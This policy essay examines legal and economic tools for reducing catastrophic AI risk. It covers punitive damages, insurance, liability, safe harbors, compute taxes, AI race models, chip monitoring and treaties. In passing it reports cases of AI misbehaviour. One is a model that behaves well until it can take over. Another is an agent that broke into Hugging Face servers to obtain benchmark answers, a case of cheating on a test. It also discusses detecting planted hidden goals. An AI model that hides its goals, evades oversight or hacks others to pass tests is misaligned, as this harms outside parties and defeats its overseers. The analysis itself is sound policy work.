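Punitive damages are money that a defendant pays on top of compensation. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes using them to "pull forward" the liability for disasters that no company could pay for. If an AI system caused a smaller harm that suggested it could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, developers should then expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect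 to cause.

In a simple version, let *q* be the chance of catastrophe, *H* the harm, *W* the developer's wealth, and *p* the chance of a near miss that leads to a successful lawsuit. The punitive damages should be:

*q* × (*H* − *W*) / *p*

With the figures above, the damages that nobody could collect have an expected value of 1% × $9.5 trillion, or $95 billion. If the chance of a near miss is 20%, the court should award $95 billion / 0.2 = $475 billion for a near miss. The developer would then expect to pay $95 billion for near misses and $5 billion for the catastrophe, which equals the full expected harm of $100 billion.

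The developer in this example could barely afford the award. If the chance of a near miss were 10%, the damages would have to be $950 billion, and bankruptcy would limit those damages too. The remedy therefore works best when near misses are common compared with disasters. Some dangers, such as a model that behaves well until it is strong enough to take over, may give no warning. The Institute for Law & AI acknowledged that liability works poorly for such risks.

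A developer might also prevent the small incidents that warn of a larger danger without reducing the danger itself. For example, it could train a model to avoid small, visible break-ins without changing whatever made the model willing to attack outsiders. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that this was a real problem and proposed basing the damages largely on how closely the two risks move together. Damages should be high if measures that halved the smaller risk would also roughly halve the larger one, and low if a developer could remove the smaller risk without affecting the larger one. This is the right principle, but courts would have to estimate a relationship that safety researchers cannot yet measure well.

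American law would also have to change. Most states reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. But in *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it had upheld a $10 million punitive award on top of $19,000 in actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. Weil's proposal would extend that reasoning about potential harm much further.

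The Hugging Face break-in would be a natural test. Porcaro described the stolen data as fairly benign, mainly the answers to a benchmark, so ordinary compensation might be small even though the same behavior from a stronger model could be disastrous. But somebody would have to sue, and a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog suggested in a comment that Hugging Face probably wouldn't, because it had since agreed to be bought by Nvidia. A law could let a state's attorney general bring such cases, as the Future of Life Institute's model bill does for catastrophic harm.

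### Compulsory insurance

Insurance makes a developer pay for risk in advance. Suppose a policy pays out $10 billion after a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening each year. The insurer would have to charge at least $100 million a year. If a safeguard cut the chance to 0.5%, the premium could fall by $50 million, so the developer would have a reason to buy the safeguard immediately, even if its managers did not expect to ever lose a lawsuit. This works only if the insurer can tell that the risk has fallen. Otherwise insurance makes developers less careful, because someone else pays for their mistakes.

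Weil's wider plan includes insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a talk announcement from Harvard College (2026). A model that could help design a pathogen would need much more insurance than one that could only write advertisements. A company could not release the more dangerous model until an insurer agreed to insure it, so in practice insurers would have some of the power of a licensing authority.

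The usual precedent is nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a large American reactor must buy private insurance, currently $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. The insurance and contributions together provide roughly $16 billion. Owners aren't liable for losses beyond that, and Congress would decide how to handle them.

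Each nuclear plant owner may have to pay for another's accident, so the owners have a reason to watch one another. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up an institute that inspects plants, and a plant's rating can affect what it pays the industry's own insurer. AI developers could share the cost of disasters in a similar way. The same comment on the AI Futures Project's blog mentions a proposal by Trout, Kvist and Dattani for an insurer that AI companies would jointly own and that would enforce safety standards.

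The nuclear scheme is a less encouraging model for covering catastrophes. Its $16 billion would cover 0.16% of a $10 trillion loss, and the cap spares owners from paying for the worst accidents. The world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, have only about $700 billion in capital. No private market could cover $10 trillion, so the government would have to insure the largest risks. It could charge developers for this, but officials would then have to estimate the risk themselves.

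Insurers are cautious even about ordinary AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Brundage and colleagues urged governments to approve or reject such requests quickly, because companies need to know whether their existing policies cover AI. Some specialist cover is available. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured companies since 2018 against AI systems that perform worse than promised. The Financial Times also reported in 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the amount much lower.

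An insurer can price the risk that a system will misread invoices, because it can test the system and count the errors, but no insurer has a record of claims for AI catastrophes. Compulsory insurance seems realistic for losses of up to perhaps several billion dollars, and it would force someone outside the developer to examine the developer's safeguards. It would not make developers pay for the full risk of a much larger disaster.

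### Rogue agents and open-weight models

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe. Experts doubted that existing American law covered rogue agents. A negligence suit, for example, could fail if the developer had taken the usual precautions and could not have foreseen what its agent would do.

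Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill this gap. Rep. Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm from their AI agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators of both parties are pushing for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

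The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, meaning anyone other than the developer or its customer. Hashim and colleagues called this ambitious. The rule would clearly apply to an agent that broke into another company's servers to cheat on a test. It would apply less clearly if a criminal had told the agent to break in, because the criminal intended the action even though the developer didn't. Bad advice to a paying customer would probably fall outside the rule.

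Critics of this kind of liability object that it could end the release of open-weight models. Kahn lists harm to open-source AI among the main drawbacks of strict liability. A developer that has to pay for harm caused by any copy of its weights, including copies it can no longer withdraw, could lose enormous sums while earning little or nothing from people who download the model for free. Its lawyers would probably advise it to keep the weights private.

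A supporter of strict liability can answer that a developer that can't afford to pay for the expected harm from a release shouldn't make the release. This argument is convincing for a model that could help thousands of people build a weapon, but much less so for ordinary models. Most of the benefit of publishing an ordinary model's weights goes to other people, so the developer would have to pay for the harm without being paid for that benefit.

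As a compromise, the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would not treat the developer as the manufacturer if a third party had substantially altered the model. But if removing an open model's safeguards counted as a substantial alteration, the developer would escape liability for misuse it could easily have predicted, and the victim would have to sue someone anonymous. It would be better to keep the developer liable for alterations it should have expected, and to apply the rule only to models above a certain level of danger. Developers could then still release small open models, but would probably keep the most capable ones on their own servers.

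Strict liability might also lead AI companies to enter their customers' lines of business, as Kahn warned. A developer that had to pay for a hospital software company's mistakes might prefer to sell the hospital software itself, so that it could control how the model was used. Limiting liability to third parties and unintended actions should reduce this pressure but not remove it.

### Safe harbors

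A safe harbor is legal protection for a company that meets a specified standard. Since 2018, an Ohio safe harbor has given companies that follow a recognized cybersecurity program a defense against some lawsuits over stolen data. SB 813, the California bill on voluntary certification, would have done something similar for AI.

Whether a safe harbor makes developers more careful depends on how much they would otherwise expect to pay. Suppose a model is expected to cause $100 million in harm. A standard safeguard costs $10 million and cuts the expected harm to $60 million. An extra safeguard costs another $10 million and cuts the harm further, to $30 million. A full safe harbor removes all liability from a developer that uses the standard safeguard.

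| | No safe harbor | Full safe harbor |
|---|---|---|
| Developer expects to pay for all the harm | Buys both safeguards, leaving $30 million in harm | Buys only the standard one, leaving $60 million |
| Developer expects to pay for 15% of the harm | Buys neither, leaving $100 million | Buys the standard one, leaving $60 million |

A safe harbor therefore weakens care if liability is strong and strengthens it if liability is weak. Protection that halved the damages would work well in both cases. The developer that expected to pay for everything would still buy both safeguards, and the one that expected to pay for 15% would find the standard safeguard barely worth buying.

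Catastrophic risk from AI looks more like the 15% case, since bankruptcy limits what developers can lose. That favors giving developers some protection from liability if they meet a demanding standard. But the example assumes that officials know which safeguard to require. The Institute for Law & AI argued that developers should face the consequences of a catastrophe whether or not they complied with the rules, so that they work out what would make a system safe instead of just following a checklist. If the standard is out of date, a full safe harbor rewards developers for safeguards that no longer work. Legislators could reduce this danger by making the protection partial and letting it expire unless officials renew the standard.

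Brundage and colleagues proposed safe harbors that would legally protect researchers and auditors who study AI systems in good faith and follow established practices. Outsiders who look for weaknesses sometimes have to break a company's terms of use, and a few might risk prosecution for hacking. Protecting them should make AI safer, because more people would look for faults, and it would not reduce what a developer owes its victims.

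### Taxes on compute or risk

A tax has an advantage over liability because the government collects it before any disaster. The developer with the 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm could owe $100 billion in advance, so it could not avoid the bill by going bankrupt after a catastrophe. But the right tax depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the true chance were 0.1%, the tax should be $10 billion, and charging $100 billion would probably stop work that was worth doing.

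A tax on compute is much easier to calculate. A 10% tax on a developer that spends $20 billion a year on computing would raise $2 billion. Gan notes that in a 2025 paper on how much to spend on reducing AI risk, the economist Charles Jones asked whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research. But a compute tax applies equally to dangerous experiments, safety research and routine customer requests. The government could exempt safety research, but tax inspectors would then have to distinguish it from capability research.

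*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) presents an economic model in which developers decide whether to release an algorithm before anyone knows how much it will harm outsiders. According to Gan's summary, taxes fall short in this setting when developers judge the risk differently. Suppose that an algorithm has a 10% chance of doing $10 billion in harm, and that the developer pays a tax equal to the harm if it occurs. A realistic developer expects to pay $1 billion. An optimist who puts the chance at 1% expects to pay $100 million and may release the algorithm when it shouldn't. A tax ten times as high would correct the optimist's decision, but the realist would then expect to pay $10 billion and would give up useful projects.

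Guerreiro and colleagues found that neither compulsory testing nor official approval was enough on its own. When testing was cheap, combining it with liability came close to the ideal result, even if developers could not pay for all the harm. This makes sense because a good test gives optimists and pessimists the same evidence. But the result depends on tests that reveal the harm, and current tests for catastrophic risk often don't.

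*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a new technology that raises productivity but may turn out to be disastrous, and assumes that society learns over time whether it is. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. An invented example shows why waiting helps. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each month. After a year without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen to about 5.7%, so wider use is less risky.

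They also found that if the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster growth can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies adopt it too quickly when they don't pay for all the damage. A rule that treats every sector alike reduces the problem but generally doesn't eliminate it, which favors stricter limits in sectors where mistakes are hard to reverse, such as power grids. The case for waiting is weaker if people learn about the dangers mainly by using the technology. In a 2025 paper that Gan cites, the economist Joshua Gans found that this kind of learning generally favors faster adoption.

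*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models what happens when compute becomes more expensive. In the model, rival developers buy compute and divide it between safety, which lowers the chance of disaster, and performance, which helps them win. If the developers are alike, a higher price makes AI safer only if performance grows faster with compute than safety does. Suppose doubling compute doubles performance but improves safety by only 41%. If a tax makes developers halve the compute they put into each, performance falls by 50% and safety by 29%, so their systems are safer relative to their power. If safety benefited more from compute than performance did, the same tax would make disaster more likely.

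Nobody has measured those two rates well enough to tell which case applies, so a compute tax could backfire. Subsidies could backfire too. In the same model, subsidizing a developer that was only somewhat more worried about safety than the others often made things worse. A government in the model could make disaster as unlikely as it liked, but only by giving one developer a subsidy large enough to put it far ahead of its rivals. A government that wanted to favor the most responsible company would therefore have to be very sure which one that was and accept a near-monopoly.

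### Prizes, tax credits and public purchasing

A prize costs the government little unless somebody succeeds, but judges must be able to recognize success. McGinnis objected to a prize for friendly AI for this reason, but a prize for a narrower achievement is more practical. The organizers could take 20 models, toss a coin for each to decide whether to give it a harmful hidden goal, and pay any team that classified at least 18 correctly. A team that guessed would succeed only about once in 5,000 tries. The winning method might still miss goals that arose by accident during training, which could look quite different from planted ones.

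A government can also promise to buy a product that does not exist yet. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, which gave manufacturers a reason to expand production. A similar promise could reward the first company to build AI chips that let inspectors verify how a developer uses them.

A tax credit pays part of the cost of safety work whether or not the work succeeds. American drug companies get a credit of 25% of the cost of testing treatments for rare diseases. At the same rate, $100 million of AI safety research would cost a developer $75 million. Much of the money would go to research that companies were planning anyway, and they would have a strong reason to describe capability research as safety research. Requiring them to publish any research they claimed the credit for, as the AI Futures Project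 suggested for compute, would discourage such mislabeling. The credit would have to be payable in cash, since a developer that makes no profit may owe no tax.

Governments can use their purchasing to encourage safety without a new tax and often without a new law. Brundage and colleagues recommended that governments buy AI only from developers that have undergone suitable audits and have explicit insurance against AI-related risks, with especially strong audit requirements in health and defense. This is a much milder measure than licensing because a company that doesn't want to meet the conditions can sell to someone else.

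The government's influence as a customer depends on how much it buys. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, such a contract is worth at most 1% of a year's sales, too little to make it delay a profitable model. Safety conditions in government contracts would matter much more if banks, hospitals and other large customers copied them. Some agencies may prefer fewer safeguards, for example if they want to use a model for military hacking, so legislators would have to set the conditions for all agencies.

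## Rivals who do not follow the rules

A tax, a safety standard or a limit on compute binds only the developers that a government can reach. Opponents of regulation argue that the others will then get to AGI first:

1. Complying with a rule costs a developer time.
2. Rivals who ignore the rule are close enough behind to use that time to overtake.
3. Those rivals take less care.
4. Nobody can detect them in time or persuade them to stop.

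If all four premises hold, a rule meant to make AGI safer makes it more likely that a careless developer will build AGI. Kaushal and Nolan made this argument in 2015, and Anthropic used a version of it in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause. The American Enterprise Institute warned that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence.

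The objection is much stronger against some measures than others. A grant for safety research does not slow anyone down, and publishing a safety framework takes more time from lawyers and managers than from researchers. A cap on research compute is supposed to slow developers down, so its supporters need a good answer to the objection.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which a journal published in 2016, gave the best-known mathematical account of such a race. It works like this:

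- Each of *n* teams has a capability somewhere between 0 and *m*, with every value equally likely. A high *m* means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
- That AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

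A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This is less strange than it sounds, because a developer may know its budget without knowing how hard AGI is to build. Take two teams that have both chosen safety *s*, and let one of them lower its safety by a tiny amount *d*:

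- **Gain:** Its chance of winning rises by *d* / *m*. Winning is worth *s* on average and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. The total gain is *d* × *s* × *e* / *m*.
- **Cost:** It would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by *d*. The cost is *d* / 2.

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the cost:

*s* × *e* / *m* = 1/2, so *s* = *m* / (2*e*)

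With *n* teams, each would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, so the general formula is:

*s* = *m* / (*n* × *e*), or 1 if this comes to more than 1

If *m* and *e* are both 1, each team chooses a safety of 0.5 when there are two teams and 0.2 when there are five. The chance of disaster is therefore 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

When both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, each has a 25% chance of winning safely, and neither can improve that chance by changing its level alone. A team that dropped to 0.4 would win more often, but its chance of winning safely would fall to 23.8%. If it rose to 0.6, the chance would be 24.3%. Yet if both teams chose complete safety, each would have a 50% chance of winning safely.

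Under the same formula, if the two teams halved their enmity to 0.5, both would choose complete safety without anyone forcing them to. Five teams with that enmity would choose a safety level of only 0.4, which is a reason to encourage mergers or joint projects. The direction of these effects seems plausible, but the numbers aren't forecasts, because nobody can measure enmity on this scale.

### Why information can make the race worse

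Now suppose every team knows every team's capability. The most capable team wins, and if *e* is 1, it chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team. If it were any more cautious, the second team could overtake it by taking fewer precautions. A leader that is ahead by 0.1 therefore takes almost no precautions.

When *m* is also 1, the average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. The chance of disaster is about 67% with two teams and 83% with five, compared with 50% and 80% when nobody knows anything.

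Information does help when the leader is far ahead. With two teams, a leader takes more care if it knows that its lead exceeds 0.5 than if it doesn't know, but a lead that large occurs only a quarter of the time. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, likewise found two opposing effects, because states may learn that they are far apart or that they are close.

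This is a reason to be careful about laws requiring disclosure, but only of some kinds, because the harm in the model comes from knowing how capable rivals are. A company's safety framework reveals little about that, and anybody can test an AI system that is already on sale. Reports on unreleased systems are more sensitive, because they could show a rival that it has nearly caught up. California and New York keep their summaries of internal use confidential, which is consistent with the model. But secrecy can also make it harder for teams to trust one another enough to reach an agreement, as Armstrong and colleagues noted.

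*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found proof of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to tell the public. A warning helps others defend themselves, but a competitor may infer from it that the laboratory is ahead and speed up. In the model, laboratories with the most valuable leads therefore stay silent more often. Paying laboratories to report produces more warnings, but also makes rivals more likely to speed up after each one. Adding a confidential reporting channel alongside public warnings reduces this effect.

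In the same model, voluntary warnings still make an accident less likely overall if the laboratory's only reward for giving them is a lower risk of a shared accident. Such a laboratory would stay silent if it expected the faster race to do more harm than the warning prevented. There is some evidence that companies react to news of progress. Ding cites OpenAI's report that it began work on a famous mathematical problem, Navier–Stokes, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. But a company might react differently to proof that a model is dangerous than to a rumor about mathematics.

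### A law that binds only the leader

The objection about rivals concerns a law that slows one team but not the other. To extend the race model to this case, suppose there are two teams, both know who is ahead and by how much, *e* is 1, and a law forces the leader to choose complete safety.

| Leader's lead | Chance of disaster without the law | Chance of disaster with the law |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | About 10% |
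| 0.8 | 20% | About 80% |

With a lead of 0.1 and no law, the leader chooses a safety of only 0.1. Under the law, the rival can win with a safety of just under 0.9. It has no reason to go lower, because a disaster would hurt it too. The law causes the leader to lose the race but makes the outcome much safer. With a lead of 0.8, the leader would have been fairly careful without the law, and the rival has to cut its safety to just under 0.2 to win.

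So in this model, a one-sided rule does the most good when rivals are close, which is when opponents think it does the most harm. This result assumes that the rival is careless only because it is racing. A rival that never takes precautions would cause a disaster whenever it won. A government that dreads the rival's victory as much as a disaster would also reject the law in both cases, however safe the rival's AI is.

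### When regulation helps and when it hurts

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when it is worth making every team follow safety rules. In their model, a team that ignores safety works *v* times as fast as a careful one, but has a probability *p* of a setback that costs it everything. Teams tend to copy whichever approach has paid better. If the race is short and the final prize is much larger than anything the teams earn along the way, there are three possibilities:

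| Risk of a setback | What teams do | What would be best for them | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* above 1 − 1/(3*v*) | Take care | Care | None |
| *p* between the two limits | Ignore safety | Care | Helps |
| *p* below 1 − 1/*v* | Ignore safety | Speed | Hurts |

If all teams ignore safety, they get the prize *v* times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Taking care is better for the group when *v*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which gives the lower limit. The two limits differ because a careless team that races a careful one takes the whole prize, so individual teams are tempted to cut corners even when doing so hurts the group.

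If ignoring safety makes a team 1.5 times as fast, enforcement helps when the risk is between 33% and 78%. If it makes a team only 1.1 times as fast, the range is about 9% to 70%. Adding more teams raises the upper limit, so regulation is useful in more cases.

In a long race, teams earn more from ordinary products than from the distant prize, and most of them are careful anyway. Han and colleagues found that teams may then be too careful, so a government would do better to encourage risk-taking when the danger is low.

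The model's main weakness is that "best" counts only the teams' own gains. A setback harms the careless team or, in an extension, the other teams, but never the public. A catastrophe from AGI would mostly hurt people outside the race, so enforcing safety could be worthwhile at a far lower risk than 9%. The model is more useful as a warning that a rule can be pointless if developers already take care, or harmful if the risk is tiny.

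### Could somebody build AGI in a garage?

McGinnis's claim that AI research needs only a garage does not fit today's frontier models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that a frontier training run in 2030 could take 2 × 10^29 operations, which would require tens of millions of advanced chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. Many steps in making AI chips also depend on only one to three companies, while each of the controlled goods used in nuclear programs has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

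As training methods improve, hardware that fits in a garage can train more capable models. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. If training has become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, matching GPT-4 at the end of 2026 would take about 2.4 × 10^22 operations. A garage-sized machine with eight H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed could do that in about three months. After about six years of improvement at the same rate, that machine could produce a capability that takes 10^27 operations today.

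This is probably too pessimistic, because some improvements help small training runs much less than large ones. But McGinnis may be right about who can eventually build AGI, even though he was wrong about who is likely to build it first. In that case, rules that rely on huge data centers would give governments several years to prepare, but not permanent control.

### How close China is

American opponents of regulation mention China more than any other rival, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far each open model trailed closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

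The gap is wider for hacking ability, which matters more for safety than an average score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, compared models on cybersecurity tests in October. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. Both sides may also have stronger models they haven't released.

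It isn't clear whether China is catching up. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's estimate of the overall gap, in *Open-weight models*, rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

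A lead of three to seven months over Chinese developers leaves time for some rules but not all. A four-week government review before release would delay sales, but researchers could keep working in the meantime. Lifland estimates that Amodei's proposed wait before using new models for AI research would delay progress by about two months, a good part of the lead. Larsen and Dean's cap on research compute would delay it by about a year, which would erase the lead if Chinese developers kept up their present pace.

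If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would probably slow down too, because they learn a lot from American work and would have less to copy. They train models on the outputs of American ones and use methods that American researchers discovered. AI Futures Project put the American lead at four to eight months, but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. If the lead is six months, Chinese developers would advance at about half their present speed on their own.

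The risk of theft strengthens this reply. American companies can't yet reliably keep out a foreign government's hackers, so a six-month lead could disappear in a week if China stole the newest model. The AI Futures Project suggested that slowing research while rapidly improving security might even leave the United States with a larger lead once AI becomes superhuman.

The group supports pacing, and nobody has tested its estimate of a year. If Chinese developers could do just as well without American models to copy, they would catch up in about six months. Still, the American government could slow its companies moderately, watch whether the gap shrank as fast as opponents fear, and lift the limit if China got too close.

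### How careful the rivals are

An American law binds all American developers, so the careless rival in the objection must be abroad or in hiding. There is some evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology that could serve both medicine and weapons, and the model refused none of the tasks.

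This is worrying, but it is weak evidence about how Z.ai would handle AGI. Users can often remove refusals from an open-weight model, so its developer gains little from training the model to refuse. A company could neglect refusals and still guard carefully against losing control of its own systems, because losing control would threaten the company itself.

China also has rules, some stricter than American ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that since August 2023, developers of public AI services that could influence opinion or mobilize people have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. But the assessment mostly concerns political content, discrimination, fair business practices and people's rights. A later national standard covers 31 kinds of risk, most of them in the same areas.

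Chinese officials have recently paid more attention to catastrophic risks from AI. In February 2025, a national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Official but nonbinding guidance covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to test their models before release. Zhang and colleagues still thought China should require tests for catastrophic risks and make developers adopt safety frameworks. The rule on services offered to the public also appears to exclude models that companies use only internally.

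China does have AI rules, but they would do little to stop a dangerous research project. A rival's caution may also depend on how the race is going. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind does not use a risky technology before it catches up, as long as the two sides are only moderately hostile or the trailing state is not very capable. If this is right, American policy can affect how careful China is, and treating the race as a fight for survival may make China more reckless.

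### Checking chips and data centers

The more computing power a secret project needs, the easier it is to find. Training a model with 10^27 operations would take 1,000 H100 chips about 80 years at 40% of their peak speed. With 100,000 chips it would take less than ten months, but the site would use more than 100 megawatts of electricity. Power companies and analysts studying satellite images would have a good chance of noticing it.

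Belfield described how governments could build up a system of checks:

1. Manufacturers give every advanced chip a unique number and enter it in a registry.
2. Owners record each sale or transfer, and auditors check chips at random.
3. Large data centers send auditors regular, anonymized reports on how they use their chips. Auditors could also send random chips a mathematical challenge, and a chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with undeclared training.
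4. Inspectors visit to compare the chips with the reports and look for tampering.

Random checks are good at catching large violations. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly moves 1% of them to another site. Inspectors who looked for 300 chips chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99^300).

The registry can't track chips that were never in it. A country might have bought them before the system began or made them in its own factories, and China has a growing chip industry. AI Futures Project calls such unmonitored hardware "dark compute" and wants governments to start limiting it now.

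Inspectors also have to know what the registered chips are doing, because the same chips can serve customers or train a new model. One option is to monitor traffic on a data center's internal network, since training usually requires chips to exchange far more data than serving customers does. Another is to modify the equipment so that it can only run finished models. A government can tamper with hardware much more skillfully than a company can. AI Futures Project therefore thinks that an international agreement needs stronger tools than a domestic law does, and that somebody has to develop them first.

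Poor monitoring can ruin an agreement even if both sides want it. In the *Racing to Ruin* (2026) model, companies facing a high risk of disaster prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they can't see clearly whether the others have stopped, each keeps going in the hope that someone else will give up first.

### Proposals for treaties

While Wilson's treaty covered several technologies, more recent proposals concentrate on AI and often on the chips that it needs.

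Belfield proposed an International AI Agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Hughes had also used as an example. The agency would spread the benefits of AI and monitor whether countries followed common safety rules. A second agreement, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would let countries import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules. Belfield also considered a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models at secure shared sites.

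*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyzes a bargain in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The Future of Life Institute went further in an October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

| Proposal | Why a country might join | Main weakness |
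|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | It gets a share of the benefits and can check on others | The agency can report cheating but would need states to punish it |
| Chip agreement | It can import advanced chips | The threat fails against a country that makes its own |
| Joint project by allies | It shares the costs and results | China would be outside and might race harder |
| Sharing discoveries | It gets knowledge it lacks | If winning is very valuable, the bargain works only when the gap is neither too large nor too small |
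| Ban on superintelligence | It avoids a shared disaster | A single violator could gain an enormous advantage |

Nuclear inspection has a mixed record. North Korea left the treaty and built a bomb, as McGinnis would point out. But President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and only nine have them today. A similar result might not be good enough for AGI, because one uncontrolled system could be a disaster for everyone. AGI inspectors would also have a harder job than the IAEA in one respect, because AI chips aren't recognizably dangerous the way bomb-grade uranium is.

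The chip agreement seems the most practical because it gives countries a reason to join and builds on existing export controls. It would work best on countries that can't make advanced chips, but China, the country that matters most, is also the most likely to stop needing imports.

### Whether a country would keep its promise

Whether it is rational for a country to break an agreement depends heavily on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues modeled two states that can each race toward superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause to make it safe.

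In a simplified version of the choice, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −*C*. If both states do the same thing, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 90% of the time (an invented figure).

- **If *C* is below about 2,** each state does better by racing whatever the other does.
- **If *C* is between about 2 and 22,** each wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races.
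- **If *C* is above about 22,** each does better by pausing whatever the other does.

A catastrophe that killed most of a country's people would surely be more than twice as bad as winning the race is good, so *C* should be above 2. The objection about rivals assumes it is lower. If leaders believe the 15% figure, their problem is probably a lack of trust, and inspections would help a great deal. But if they think the risk is 0.1%, they will want to race unless *C* is in the hundreds.

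States also aren't evenly matched. Roussel and colleagues found cases in which the leading state prefers to pause while the state behind prefers to race, because the one behind sees a chance to overtake. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, but the model does not assume that a ban would work. The model leaves out the difficulty of verification, which could be enough to prevent an agreement.

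In 2009, Shulman and Armstrong suggested that AGI could be so destabilizing that world leaders would cooperate more than usual. Kaj Sotala and colleagues contrast this with Mark Gubrud's 1997 argument that molecular nanotechnology, which would build products atom by atom, could make countries more self-reliant and so make cooperation much harder. AGI could contribute to this.

Shulman and Armstrong's hope depends on leaders believing the danger is real. President Trump was still calling it a hoax in September 2026, although China's emergency planning and the alarm in Congress suggest that attitudes can change. Gubrud's fear has not come true so far. Countries depend on one another for AI chips more than for almost any other product, and this dependence would make a chip agreement enforceable.

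Both could be right at different times. As AI becomes more capable, leaders have more reason to fear it, but AI could also help a country design its own chips and run its own factories. If leaders wait until the danger is obvious, the countries they most need to persuade may no longer need anything from them. That is a strong reason to negotiate inspections and chip controls early, even if the first agreement covers little more than a registry of chips.
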